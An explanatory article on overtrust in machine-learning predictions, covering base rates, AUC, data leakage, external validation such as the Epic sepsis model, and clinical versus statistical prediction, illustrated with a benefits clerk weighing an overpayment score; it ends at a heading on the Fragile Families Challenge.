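# Overtrust in machine-learning predictions

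## What does it mean to trust a machine prediction too much?

Overtrust in machine-learning predictions means trusting a system more than the evidence about it supports. These systems are predictive models, which are programs fitted to past data that output a label, a number or a probability for a new case. Research on the problem is older than modern machine learning. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) traces it to studies of workers who had to decide when to rely on the automated equipment they operated. Researchers have since applied the same ideas to medical diagnosis, law enforcement, financial investment and advice from large language models. The opposite error is to reject a good prediction because it came from a machine, and so lose whatever benefit it would have brought.

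Suppose a clerk in a benefits office opens a new claim, and next to the applicant's name the screen shows 0.82, a model's estimate of the probability that the office will overpay this claimant within twelve months. The clerk can approve the claim or send it to an investigator, which would delay the money by six weeks. She has a few minutes per claim, doesn't know how the model works, and sees nothing wrong in the file. How much she should rely on the number depends first on how it was produced.

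### Training and testing

The model's developer starts with, say, 50,000 old claims whose outcome the office already knows. Each record holds some inputs (household size, declared income, number of address changes) and the outcome, overpaid or not. The developer sets aside 10,000 records and trains the program on the other 40,000, the training set. The program begins with more or less arbitrary weights for the inputs, computes a probability for every claim, compares it with the actual outcome, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. Then the developer runs the finished model on the 10,000 held-out claims, the test set, and counts how often it is right. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the whole procedure as inductive inference, which means reasoning from seen cases to unseen ones.

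The held-out claims matter because a model can fit past claims perfectly and still be unable to predict new ones. Suppose a coin toss had settled which claims the office overpaid. A program flexible enough to memorise every record would still score 100% on the 40,000 training claims, but it would be right only about half the time on the other 10,000. According to Colyer (2014), in *A few useful things to know about machine learning*, testing on the training data is the most common beginner's mistake and produces an illusion of success. Experts can run into a milder form of this problem. In *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, a case study from the 1990s, Faraway and Chatfield fitted a variety of networks to a well-known series of airline data and found that a network that fit the data well could still forecast poorly outside it.

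A good test result is evidence of how well the model will predict across many new claims, provided that no information from the test set got into the training data (an error called leakage) and that the share of claims ending in overpayment (the base rate) is about the same among new claims as among the old ones. If the model's probabilities match observed frequencies, about 82 of every 100 claims with a score of 0.82 will end in an overpayment and about 18 will not. The clerk cannot tell from the score which group this applicant belongs to.

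A neural network is a predictive model. The simplest predictive models multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. A network contains many small units that each do this and then pass the sum through a fixed function f, so that a unit's output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are inputs, the w's are weights and b is a constant. The function bends what would otherwise be a straight line, for example by turning every negative sum into zero. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs to the next, and with enough layers the network can represent patterns that no developer spelled out, such as address changes that matter only when declared income is low. Training works as before, but with far more weights to adjust. The use of networks with many layers is called "deep learning".

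How much deep learning helps depends on the data. It made it practical to analyze images and video, which older methods handled badly. The case for it is weaker on data like the clerk's, a table with a few dozen columns. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) argued that almost all methods perform similarly for many applications, and that deep learning had no advantage on most problems outside computer vision. They were judging the methods of 2019, so this may no longer hold. Still, the clerk can learn nothing about accuracy from the words "neural network" in a sales brochure, but she could learn a good deal from a test on held-out claims from her own office.

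### Two senses of "prediction"

Machine-learning researchers call any output of a model a prediction, even if it isn't about the future. For example, a program that labels a photograph "cat" has made a prediction. The clerk's 0.82 is a forecast, a prediction about something that has not happened yet.

A forecast of an overpayment is harder to check than a finding about what a claim contains now. If the same office ran another model to flag claims with a wrong income figure, an investigator could check a flag the same day by calling the employer. Nobody can check the forecast for a year, and in that time the claimant may find work or separate from a partner, neither of which appears in the file. The office's own action can also prevent the check, because if an investigator corrects the claim, the overpayment never occurs and no one learns whether it would have.

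The double meaning of "predict" has drawn complaints. AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* separates problems of perception (what is in this picture), problems of judgment, and social prediction, such as who will commit a crime or do well in a job, and calls the three radically different. The essay at first gave the impression that deep-learning researchers confuse the two senses of the word. According to a later correction, researchers know the difference but are surprised to hear how low the best accuracy figures for social prediction are and how hard it is to beat simple regression. In the corrected version, the vocabulary misleads outsiders, especially policy makers. That claim is more believable than the first, though the essay gives no worked example of a policy that went wrong this way. In a comment on the essay, a reader calls the verb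 "predict" a "wishful mnemonic", a phrase the AI researcher Drew McDermott coined for program names that overstate what the program does.

Machine-learning models can forecast as well as label. Plus, a mathematics magazine, describes how researchers have a network learn its own model of the weather from data, where they would once have started from the equations of physics. Publishing a forecast does not change the weather, and meteorologists have long records of it. A benefits claimant may act differently because of a prediction, and the records are more limited. How well a model can forecast therefore depends on what it is forecasting and on the available records, but the word "prediction" obscures these differences.

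### Trust, reliance and overtrust

Everyday speech runs together what the clerk thinks of the system and what she does with its output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on decisions made with AI advice, keep them apart. Trust is an attitude: a person's expectation that a system will help under uncertainty. Reliance is behaviour, and an observer can record it case by case, as the clerk follows the score, adjusts it or rejects it. The two often come apart:

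- The clerk thinks the score is worthless, but an office rule obliges her to refer every claim above 0.8. She relies on the system and does not trust it.
- A colleague admires the system and works at a desk where the software is not installed. He trusts it and does not rely on it.
- The score is wrong for this claim, a letter in the file shows why, and the clerk refers the claim anyway. This is over-reliance, following a prediction that she should have rejected.
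- The score is right, and the clerk overrides it because the applicant sounded honest on the phone. This is under-reliance.

Overtrust is an attitude. If the developer tested the model only on claims from another city, and the clerk believes it is almost never wrong, she overtrusts it. She may overtrust it for months without ever over-relying on it, as long as the model happens to be right about the claims she handles. The clerk who obeys the rule may over-rely on the model every day without overtrusting it, and training her to be more sceptical would not help, because the problem is the rule. Raees and Papangelis point out that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately, which is why experiments on the question record behaviour as well as opinions.

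Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it. For example, a writer may accept a spell-checker's wrong replacement for a correct word, or miss a misspelling because the program did not underline it. Raees and Papangelis name automation bias as a source of over-reliance, along with complacency, which means paying less attention to a system that usually works. Neither requires a high opinion of the system. A clerk in a hurry may accept the software's prediction without reading the letter in the file, even if she would rate the software as mediocre.

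The goal in most of this research is appropriate reliance, which means following a system's good advice and rejecting its bad advice. Raees and Papangelis argue that a person who accepts everything from an accurate system may get good results but is merely complying, because she has not told the correct advice from the incorrect. This standard is somewhat harsh. Suppose the system is right on 95 claims in 100, the clerk on her own is right on 80, and nothing she can see distinguishes the five bad scores. Accepting all 100 is then the best she can do, but a researcher who scores her afterwards will find five cases of over-reliance. The definition should require people to separate good advice from bad only as far as the two can be told apart, which with forecasts is often not very far.

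### Warranted trust

Benk and Sokol, drawing on earlier work on trust in AI, explain that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose two clerks use the same good system. One trusts it because she has seen how it did on last year's held-out claims, and the other because the screen looks professional and the vendor's representative was confident. Both make fewer mistakes by following the scores, but the second clerk's trust is unwarranted. It may not be overtrust, since the amount could happen to match what the test results would justify.

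The two clerks differ in how they would respond if the system got worse. If a poor model replaced the current one behind the same screen, the first clerk's trust would fall once the new test results arrived, while the second clerk's would not change. Experimenters test whether trust is appropriate in much the same way. According to Benk and Sokol, they usually vary how trustworthy a system is and watch whether people's reliance changes with it.

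A single outcome can't show whether someone trusted a prediction too much. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. A decision tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. Likewise, about 18 of every 100 claims that the clerk sees scored at 0.82 will never lead to an overpayment, as an accurate score of 0.82 implies.

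Benk and Sokol also use the hiker to raise a broader objection. Checking whether trust matches trustworthiness requires someone to be able to say which outputs are correct, and that is possible only when the question has a fixed and knowable answer. The length of a path has such an answer, but whether to walk on or turn back and wait for the fog to lift may not. Trust in the score still matters, and Benk and Sokol do not claim otherwise. But even if the clerk is fully justified in trusting the 0.82, the clerk must still decide whether a likely overpayment justifies leaving the applicant without money for six weeks, which the model was not built to answer.

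### "Magic pixie dust"

People who work with machine learning complain that outsiders think adding it will make any forecast reliable. The statistician Robert Kass writes in *The Two Cultures* that non-experts seem to feel that "sprinkling some machine learning dust" on a data problem will work by magic. Peggy Johnson, then an executive at Microsoft, told a conference that companies wrongly think of AI as "fairy dust", CIO Dive reported. It is unclear who first used the dust image, but Dr. Chuck, in *Comment*, answers a blog post on machine learning and fairy dust whose web address carries a date in July 2011, so a version of it was in use by then. Product designers have meanwhile embraced the association with magic, and Berkman Klein Center's *AI is ‘Magic’* (2026) points to the "sparkle" emoji that AI products have adopted.

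One way to trust a machine prediction too much is to believe that an algorithm can extract answers from data that do not contain them. In *Machine learning and magic*, Cook recalls a software demonstration where some of the audience's questions implied this belief. He compares it with a puzzle from his childhood. If a lie detector could detect lies, one could say "IBM stock will go up tomorrow" and learn from the machine whether it will. But a polygraph registers only the body's reactions, and a learning algorithm only searches for patterns in the records it receives, which may contain none. The coin-toss claims above are the clearest example, since no method will beat 50% on new tosses. The confusion predates computers. A reader of Cook's post quotes Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of calculating engines, whom people twice asked whether his machine would give right answers to wrong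 figures.

The phrase "magical pixie dust" appears in a 2021 post that Symmetrical Data Security republished. Its author describes friends bringing him a handful of measurements, such as a protein's concentration from Monday to Friday, and asking for an algorithm to forecast Saturday. He usually told them to look hard at the numbers and guess. To test how bad such guesses are, he took four common datasets, chose one input and one outcome in each, and split the points into a training set and a test set. He drew 25 plausible curves by hand through the training points and used their average to predict the test points. He then had six standard methods, including a small neural network, predict the same points. The figures below are root mean squared errors, which measure the typical size of a miss, so lower is better.

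| Dataset | Hand-drawn curves | Best of six methods | Worst of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house values | 0.178 | 0.177 | 0.192 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.230 | 0.225 | 0.232 |
| Iris petal width | 0.181 | 0.182 | 0.192 |
| Wine alcohol content | 0.204 | 0.200 | 0.212 |

The curves performed about as well as the algorithms on every dataset, and slightly better than all of them on the iris data. This was one afternoon's project by a person with years of experience in machine learning, using datasets that practitioners know well, and the gaps are small enough that a different split of the points might change the ranking. The project still illustrates the complaint, because data with one input and a modest number of points held little for a more sophisticated method to find.

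The better advocates of this complaint acknowledge its limits. One of them, who drew the curves, assumes that machine learning will beat any manual prediction on much larger datasets. Colyer says that learning cannot get something from nothing but does get more from less, and that it needs knowledge of the subject as well as data. That knowledge can now come from the model. A language model trained on a large part of the world's published text contains a lot of information that is not in the table of five protein measurements, so it may predict Saturday's level better than the table alone would allow. But it still can't predict Saturday's level reliably if the level depends on something recorded in neither the table nor the text, such as whether a technician leaves the incubator door open on Friday night.

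## Why do reported accuracy figures overstate what models can do?

A vendor could truthfully tell the benefits office that its model is 90% accurate and still leave the clerk expecting too much of it. The usefulness of a 90% accurate model depends on how common overpayments are.

### Base rates

A medical screening test can have high overall accuracy even when most of the people it flags are healthy. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a disease, a base rate of 1%. A test flags 90% of the people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who do not (its specificity). It therefore flags 90 of the 100 sick people and 990 of the 9,900 healthy people. Of the 1,080 people with a positive result, only 90, or about 8%, are sick. The test is still right about 9,000 of the 10,000 people, so its maker can call it 90% accurate.

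Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, warn that a model can reach a high accuracy by always predicting the more common outcome. If 100 people in a town of 10,000 were sick, a doctor who told everyone they were healthy, without testing anybody, would be right 9,900 times, or 99% of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews of errors in research that uses machine learning, four of which reported badly chosen measures. An accuracy figure for a rare outcome means little without a baseline, in this case the accuracy of always predicting that the outcome won't happen.

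The same test looks much better where the disease is more common:

| Base rate | Sick people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |

If a developer tries the test on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, nine in ten of the people it flags will be sick. That share falls to about one in twelve when a hospital uses the same test on the general public, because a much smaller proportion of the public is sick.

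Still, a test can be useful when only 8% of the people it flags are sick. The flagged group is about a ninth of the town and contains 90% of the sick people, so a doctor could sensibly offer all of them a cheap follow-up test. But an office that withheld money from 1,080 people on the same evidence would harm 990 of them for no reason.

### What AUC measures

Because accuracy depends heavily on the base rate, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve") instead. This is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random case with the outcome than to a random case without it. Suppose three overpaid claims scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two correctly paid claims scored 0.5 and 0.2. The overpaid claim has the higher score in five of the six possible pairings of an overpaid claim with a correctly paid one, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does giving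 every claim the same score, because every pair is then a tie and a tie counts as half.

AUC doesn't change with the base rate, so a model can't get a good AUC by always predicting the common outcome, but AUC also can't show how many of the model's flags will be false. The screening test has an AUC of 0.90 in every row of the table above, whether 8% or 90% of its flags are right.

AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. If a developer halved every score, so that the clerk's 0.82 became 0.41, the AUC would stay the same, although the two versions can't both match the observed frequency of overpayments. AUC also counts a mistake in the middle of the ranking as heavily as one at the top, which may not suit the user. An office that can investigate only 1% of its claims needs the top of the ranking to be right, and mistakes further down matter little. The choice of measure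 can even change which model appears best. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran experiments on 2,047 public datasets and found that switching measures changed how the models ranked on 31% of them.

A reported AUC may also depend on very few cases. Blair and Sambanis built a model to forecast the start of civil wars, but Kapoor and Narayanan found that its test data included only 11 such starts. Moving one of them from the top of the model's ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by about 0.09. Blair and Sambanis reported an AUC of 0.85, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model did not do significantly better than the baseline models in the same paper.

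### Leakage

Accuracy and AUC can mislead readers even when the developer has computed them correctly. Leakage makes the figures themselves wrong, usually too high. Kapoor and Narayanan define it as a relationship between the inputs and the outcome that exists only because of how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relationship is absent in real use, so the accuracy that came from it disappears too. They sort leakage into three families:

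- Information from the test set gets into the training process.
- The model uses inputs that it should not have.
- The test set differs from the cases that the researchers are making claims about.

A well-known textbook example of test data getting into training involves cross-validation, which researchers use when they have too few records to set many aside for testing. They split the records into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. They average the five results to estimate the error. *Generalization*, a set of lecture slides by Muandet and Vreeken, describes a case with 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 inputs per sample. The inputs are random numbers unrelated to the class, so any model's true error rate is 50%. A researcher picks the 100 inputs that correlate most strongly with the class across all 50 samples,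 including those she later tests on. She then uses those 100 inputs to cross-validate a classifier that gives each test sample the class of the most similar training sample. The average error over 50 simulations is 3%.

The researcher's mistake is that she uses all the samples to choose the inputs, including the samples she later tests on. With only 50 samples, a meaningless input often correlates a little with the class by chance, and out of 5,000 such inputs, well over a hundred will have a correlation stronger than 0.3 in either direction. She keeps the inputs with the strongest correlations, and these chance correlations also appear in the test samples because she used those samples to choose the inputs. Muandet and Vreeken show that in a random set of 10 samples, the chosen inputs still have an average correlation of 0.28 with the class, when it should be about zero. The classifier never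 trained on the test samples, so she may believe that her test was valid. To avoid the error, she has to choose the inputs again in every round of cross-validation, using only that round's training samples.

Researchers have overstated accuracy by using the same samples to select a model's inputs and to test the model. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a section of an online textbook, describes analyses of gene activity with fewer than 100 samples and between 2,000 and 7,000 inputs. Cross-validation gave error rates very close to zero, but the rates were 15% to 20% higher on samples that had not been used to select the inputs. In one case, the cross-validated error could still be zero after the analysts scrambled the class labels.

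Filtering the inputs on all the data is not always safe, even if the filter ignores the outcome. Muandet and Vreeken allow such filters as an exception, for example one that keeps the inputs that vary the most. But *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised pre-processing* (2019) simulates a regression with many inputs, applies that filter to the training and validation data together, and finds that the measured error can differ a lot from the true error.

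A single illegitimate input can also inflate reported accuracy. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be a field for the date of a repayment letter. Clerks fill it in only after they discover an overpayment, so it predicts overpayments almost perfectly in the old records and is blank on every new claim. A developer in another city might not know enough about how the office works to notice the problem.

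Finally, the test cases may be unlike the real ones. If the developer pools ten years of claims and splits them at random, the model learns from claims filed after some of the test claims, which is impossible in a real forecast. The same household may also appear in both the training and test sets. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) discusses this kind of overlap for drones that read people's gestures. A rescue drone will have to read strangers' gestures, so testing it on the people who supplied its training data doesn't measure how well it will do that. According to the paper, such leakage often goes unnoticed because its only symptoms may be things like unusually high accuracy. Researchers can also make a test too easy by leaving out the hard cases. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an autism study that excluded borderline diagnoses.

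### How much leakage inflates results

In the textbook example, leakage makes a useless model appear almost perfect, but most leakage has a much smaller effect. Roth ran a correct procedure and a deliberately faulty one on the same datasets and measured how much the fault raised the AUC.

| Fault | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling or similar preparation on all the data before the split | under 0.005 |
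| Using test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Trying several algorithms on the test data and reporting the best | 0.013 |
| Mixing past and future records, where the data really change over time | 0.023 |
| Trying several configurations of a model on the test data and reporting the best | 0.040 |
| Training from ten random starting points and reporting the best | 0.045 |
| Copies of test records in the training data, at the most extreme settings | over 0.07 |

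Leaving out some records during data preparation has little effect on reported accuracy, because it barely changes an average computed from 1,900 records (the median dataset size here). Reporting the best of ten attempts has a larger effect, because ten equally good models will get slightly different test results by chance, and the highest result is partly luck. This effect shrinks as the dataset grows. Roth found that picking the best random start stopped helping at about 5,000 records, so a developer with 50,000 old claims would gain almost nothing from reporting the best attempt.

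An error that raises a score by 0.04 can let a model pass a hospital's minimum score when it should fail, or change the ranking of models that differ by 0.02. It matters little if the only question is whether a model works at all. Roth is the study's only author and has also proposed programming rules that prevent repeated use of a test set. The datasets are tables of independent records, so the results may not carry over to images or text. But Roth formed hypotheses on half of the datasets and checked them on the other half, where all the testable effects appeared again.

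The usual margins of error are also unreliable. Roth found that 95% confidence intervals computed from cross-validation in the most common way contain the true value only about 55% of the time.

A whole research community can also reuse a test set, with each group keeping whatever scored well on it. Roth cites Recht and colleagues (2019), who followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Every model's accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. Roth treats the drop as evidence of years of reuse, but slightly harder photographs in the new set would have had the same effect.

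### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan keep a running list of reviews that found such errors. Their 2023 article counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their table in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, lists 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers. The total grew because more reviews were added, which is not evidence that researchers have become more careless.

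Kapoor and Narayanan present their count as a lower bound because different fields use different names for the same errors, which made a systematic search difficult. They add that most reviewers read only the papers and did not check the code, which may contain more errors. Twenty of the 41 reviews in the table state how many papers they examined. Those 20 covered 1,014 papers and found problems in 560, or 55%. The rate varies widely, from 18 of 122 papers in a neuroimaging review to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging, and one review of legal research accounts for almost a quarter of the 648 affected papers. People are more likely to review a field when they already suspect something is wrong with it, so 55% is probably too high for machine-learning research as a whole. The list covers only scientific papers and gives no error rate for commercial products.

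A paper can be on the list and still have a correct conclusion. According to Princeton University, a failure of this kind means that the evidence falls short of the accepted standard or that the claim applies more narrowly than stated. Someone has to correct the error and rerun the analysis to find out whether the result holds.

### Civil-war forecasts

Kapoor and Narayanan checked for leakage in research on civil-war prediction, where several papers in leading political-science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. They found 124 papers, of which 12 focused on predicting civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the same four that claimed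 complex models performed better.

Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood and, separately, Wang incorrectly reused a dataset filled in this way. Kaufman and colleagues used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. After these errors were corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In Wang's paper, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

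Roth's finding that preparing all the data together hardly matters doesn't rule out a large effect from filled-in values in a particular dataset with many gaps. The finding is an average over thousands of records, which can hide large effects in individual ones. If a program guesses a country's missing income figure from records that include whether war broke out, the guess can contain part of the answer the model is supposed to predict.

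Leakage can also distort comparisons between methods. Kapoor and Narayanan found that it affected both simple and complex models, but the complex ones picked up the false patterns more easily. When Roth planted copies of test records in the training data, flexible methods such as decision trees gained much more than simple ones. A flawed test may therefore make the more sophisticated method look better even when it has no real advantage, which would encourage unfounded faith in such methods.

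The corrected models still forecast civil wars about as well as logistic regression, which researchers had originally used to explain past wars without trying to make it forecast well. But there was no longer a reason to prefer the complex models. The reanalysis covers only a dozen papers on one outcome, and it does not establish whether better methods or data could improve the forecasts or whether civil wars are simply hard to forecast.

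### External validation

A test without leakage gives a fair estimate of accuracy for cases like those in the test set, but another hospital may have older patients, different scanners or different record-keeping habits. External validation, which means testing the model on data from a place or time not used to build it, measures how much these differences affect accuracy. Kapoor and Narayanan cite pneumonia models trained on one hospital's images that did not generalize to another's because the hospitals produced images in subtly different ways.

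Models that looked for COVID-19 in chest scans had similar problems. Princeton University's table lists a 2021 review by Roberts and colleagues that examined 62 papers and found problems in 16, including missing test sets, duplicates across training and test data, and biased samples. Biased samples are a particular risk when researchers assemble scans in a hurry. If most of the scans with the disease come from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another, a program can score well by recognising the hospital. It would pass a test on held-out scans from the same two hospitals, but fail at a third that uses the same scanner for sick and healthy patients.

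The best-known external validation tested a model that forecasts which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems includes the model in its electronic health records software. The model is a form of logistic regression that Epic developed and validated on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It had neither an exotic algorithm nor a small dataset, the usual explanations when a model performs poorly. Epic said 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

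*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations. The model's AUC was 0.63, meaning that given one hospitalization with sepsis and one without, it scored the one with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers called this "substantially worse" than the figure Epic had reported. Hospitals across the country had adopted the model before this study, which the researchers described as the first independent validation.

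Part of the gap between reported and actual performance comes from disagreement about what to count. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan, reports one researcher's view that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The definition affects when sepsis is recorded as starting as well as how many cases are counted. If the recorded start comes hours after a doctor has begun treatment, an alert between those two times counts as a successful forecast, although it gave the doctor no new information. Two honest analysts can therefore get different AUCs for the same model, and a hospital has to ask which definition matches the moment when a warning would help.

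The 0.63 figure also doesn't apply to every hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022, which found that performance varied by hospital. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's version of the announcement. One possible reason is that very ill patients without sepsis can look a lot like patients who have it.

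An AUC of 0.63 is still better than chance, and that figure alone doesn't determine whether the alerts help patients, which also depends on what the staff would have noticed without them. But a hospital with a large cancer ward has reason to expect the model to perform worse than Epic's figure implies. Before anyone acts on an alert, the hospital can measure the difference by running the model on its own past records, using its doctors' definition of sepsis.

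## When does a machine prediction deserve trust?

Suppose the benefits office has tested its overpayment model on its own past claims, without leakage, and the model did better than the clerks. A clerk could then reason as follows:

1. The model has a better record than I have on claims like this one.
2. I can't tell where it errs.
3. So I should follow it.

If the clerk only wants to be right as often as possible, the conclusion follows. In the earlier example, the model is right on 95 claims in 100 and she is right on 80. If both answer only yes or no, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Let a be the share of all claims on which only the model is right, and b the share on which only the clerk is right. The claims that both get right add equally to both records, so a − b equals the difference between the records, 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. The model is therefore right in most of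 their disagreements, whether or not the two tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated, a is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 and b is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, so the model is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements.

The clerk can improve on the model only if she can find a kind of case in which she is usually right when they disagree. The second premise rules this out. The remaining question is how often the two premises are true.

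### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists were the first to collect much evidence on whether people or formulas predict better. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and a formula predicted the same outcomes, such as students' grades, parole violations and recovery from mental illness. A prediction is clinical if an expert weighs the information in her head, and statistical if it comes from a fixed rule. In all but one of the studies, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. In one comparison, counsellors predicted college grades from interviews, several tests and school records, and did no better than a formula that used only class rank and an aptitude score.

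*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) repeated the comparison with 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. More experience did not narrow the gap, and experts did relatively worse when they had interview material. In an earlier article, Grove and Meehl found no obvious feature shared by the eight studies in which experts did better. They suspected that those results were due to chance and the extra information the experts had received.

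One advantage of a formula is consistency. A tired clerk may treat two identical claims differently, which adds errors without adding information.

These findings support following a formula by default, but they have limits. Researchers could only study questions for which somebody had recorded both the relevant facts and the outcome, and formulas probably perform best on such questions. Most of the formulas were simple, so the findings aren't evidence for choosing a neural network over a regression. A formula can also beat an expert when both are bad at the task. The clerk also probably doesn't know her own record, a problem the studies avoided. Unless the office logged her judgments before she saw the scores and later compared them with the outcomes, neither she nor her manager can say whether she is right on 80 claims in 100 or on 96.

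### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

Comparing a machine's record with a human's is harder when the human's decision determines which outcomes are seen. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and under state law the judge is supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant won't return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied 758,027 such cases from arrests between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on released defendants to predict missed court dates from age, the current charge and the criminal record. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court.

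If the model would have released a defendant whom the judge jailed, nobody can check whether he would have come back to court. Released defendants with the same age, charge and record may be a poor guide to what he would have done, because the judge may have jailed him over something in the courtroom that is not in the data.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Courts assign cases more or less by rota, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 83 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 70. The researchers start with the 83 and treat the 13 whom the model ranks as riskiest as if they had been jailed. That leaves 70 released defendants, as many as the strict judges release, and the outcomes of all 70 are on record. In comparisons of this kind, the model's choices of whom to jail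 prevented more missed court dates than the strict judges' choices did.

The study's best-known figures go further but are less secure, because they rely on guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In its simulations, a release rule based on the model could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed court dates. Much of the gain remained when the researchers assumed that jailed defendants were moderately riskier than they looked on paper. No court used the model in the study, and a judge who follows the law on missed court dates may still care about other things, such as whether a defendant has children at home.

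The researchers also trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions from the file, and it made better decisions than the judges did. Departing from their usual pattern, whether because of their mood or something not in the file, such as a defendant's manner, seems to have hurt the judges' predictions more often than it helped.

The benefits office has the same problem with the claims it investigates, and it could copy the comparison of strict and lenient judges. If some clerks refer many more claims than others, and the office assigns claims without regard to their contents, it can start with the claims that the lenient clerks approved and identify those the model would have referred.

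### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. An equation gives a probability of 0.90 that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. The equation has no input for broken legs, because they are too rare to matter in the data used to build it, but anyone can see that he is now unlikely to go.

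Probability theory can show how much a new fact should change a prediction. The clerk's score of 0.82 corresponds to odds of 0.82 to 0.18, or about 4.6 to 1. To account for a fact the model lacks, she multiplies the odds by the fact's frequency among claims that end in an overpayment, divided by its frequency among claims that don't. Suppose the file contains a letter from the employer confirming the applicant's income, and such letters are a tenth as common among overpaid claims as among other claims. The odds fall to about 0.46 to 1, a probability of 0.31. Suppose instead that the applicant sounded honest on the phone, and that this is nine-tenths as common among overpaid claims as among other claims. The probability then falls only from 0.82 to 0.80.

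Both ratios should come from claims with the same model inputs. If the employer's letter is already one of those inputs, the clerk who adjusts the prediction for it counts the letter twice.

In practice, people see too many exceptions like the broken leg. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, reviewed studies in which clinicians could see a formula's output and overrule it. The clinicians generally did no better than the formula alone, because their wrong corrections outnumbered their right ones. Dawes and his co-authors thought that clinicians might gain an advantage if they overruled the formula less often, but said that nobody had studied this properly. So although the broken leg is good evidence that exceptions exist, it gives little reason to think that a particular clerk can recognise them.

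People can also measure a model's errors without understanding how it works. In Quanta Magazine's *How Is AI Changing the Science of Prediction?*, the statistician Emmanuel Candès imagines a university that uses an opaque model to predict applicants' grades. The university tests the model on past students whose records weren't used to train it, and records the errors. If 90% of the predictions were within 0.5 grade points of the true grade, the university can report each new prediction as plus or minus 0.5 and expect that range to contain the true grade about 90% of the time. The method assumes that new applicants resemble the students in the test, but it assumes nothing about how the model works.

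The width of the interval can vary with the type of student. Two applicants could both have a predicted grade of 3.4, with an interval of 3.3 to 3.5 for one and 2.9 to 3.9 for the other, and an admissions officer has much more reason to rely on the narrower one. Similarly, the benefits office may find that its model is accurate for people in steady jobs and close to guessing for the self-employed. The clerk could then follow the model for the first group and read the file more carefully for the second. This works only for groups that the office thought to check and that contain enough past claims, and it doesn't warn the clerk when a particular claim involves an unusual fact that the model doesn't take into account.

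### The Fragile Families Challenge

The argument for deferring to a model is that it predicts better than the person, but a model can do that and still predict badly. The clearest example comes from a large collaboration among social scientists and data scientists.

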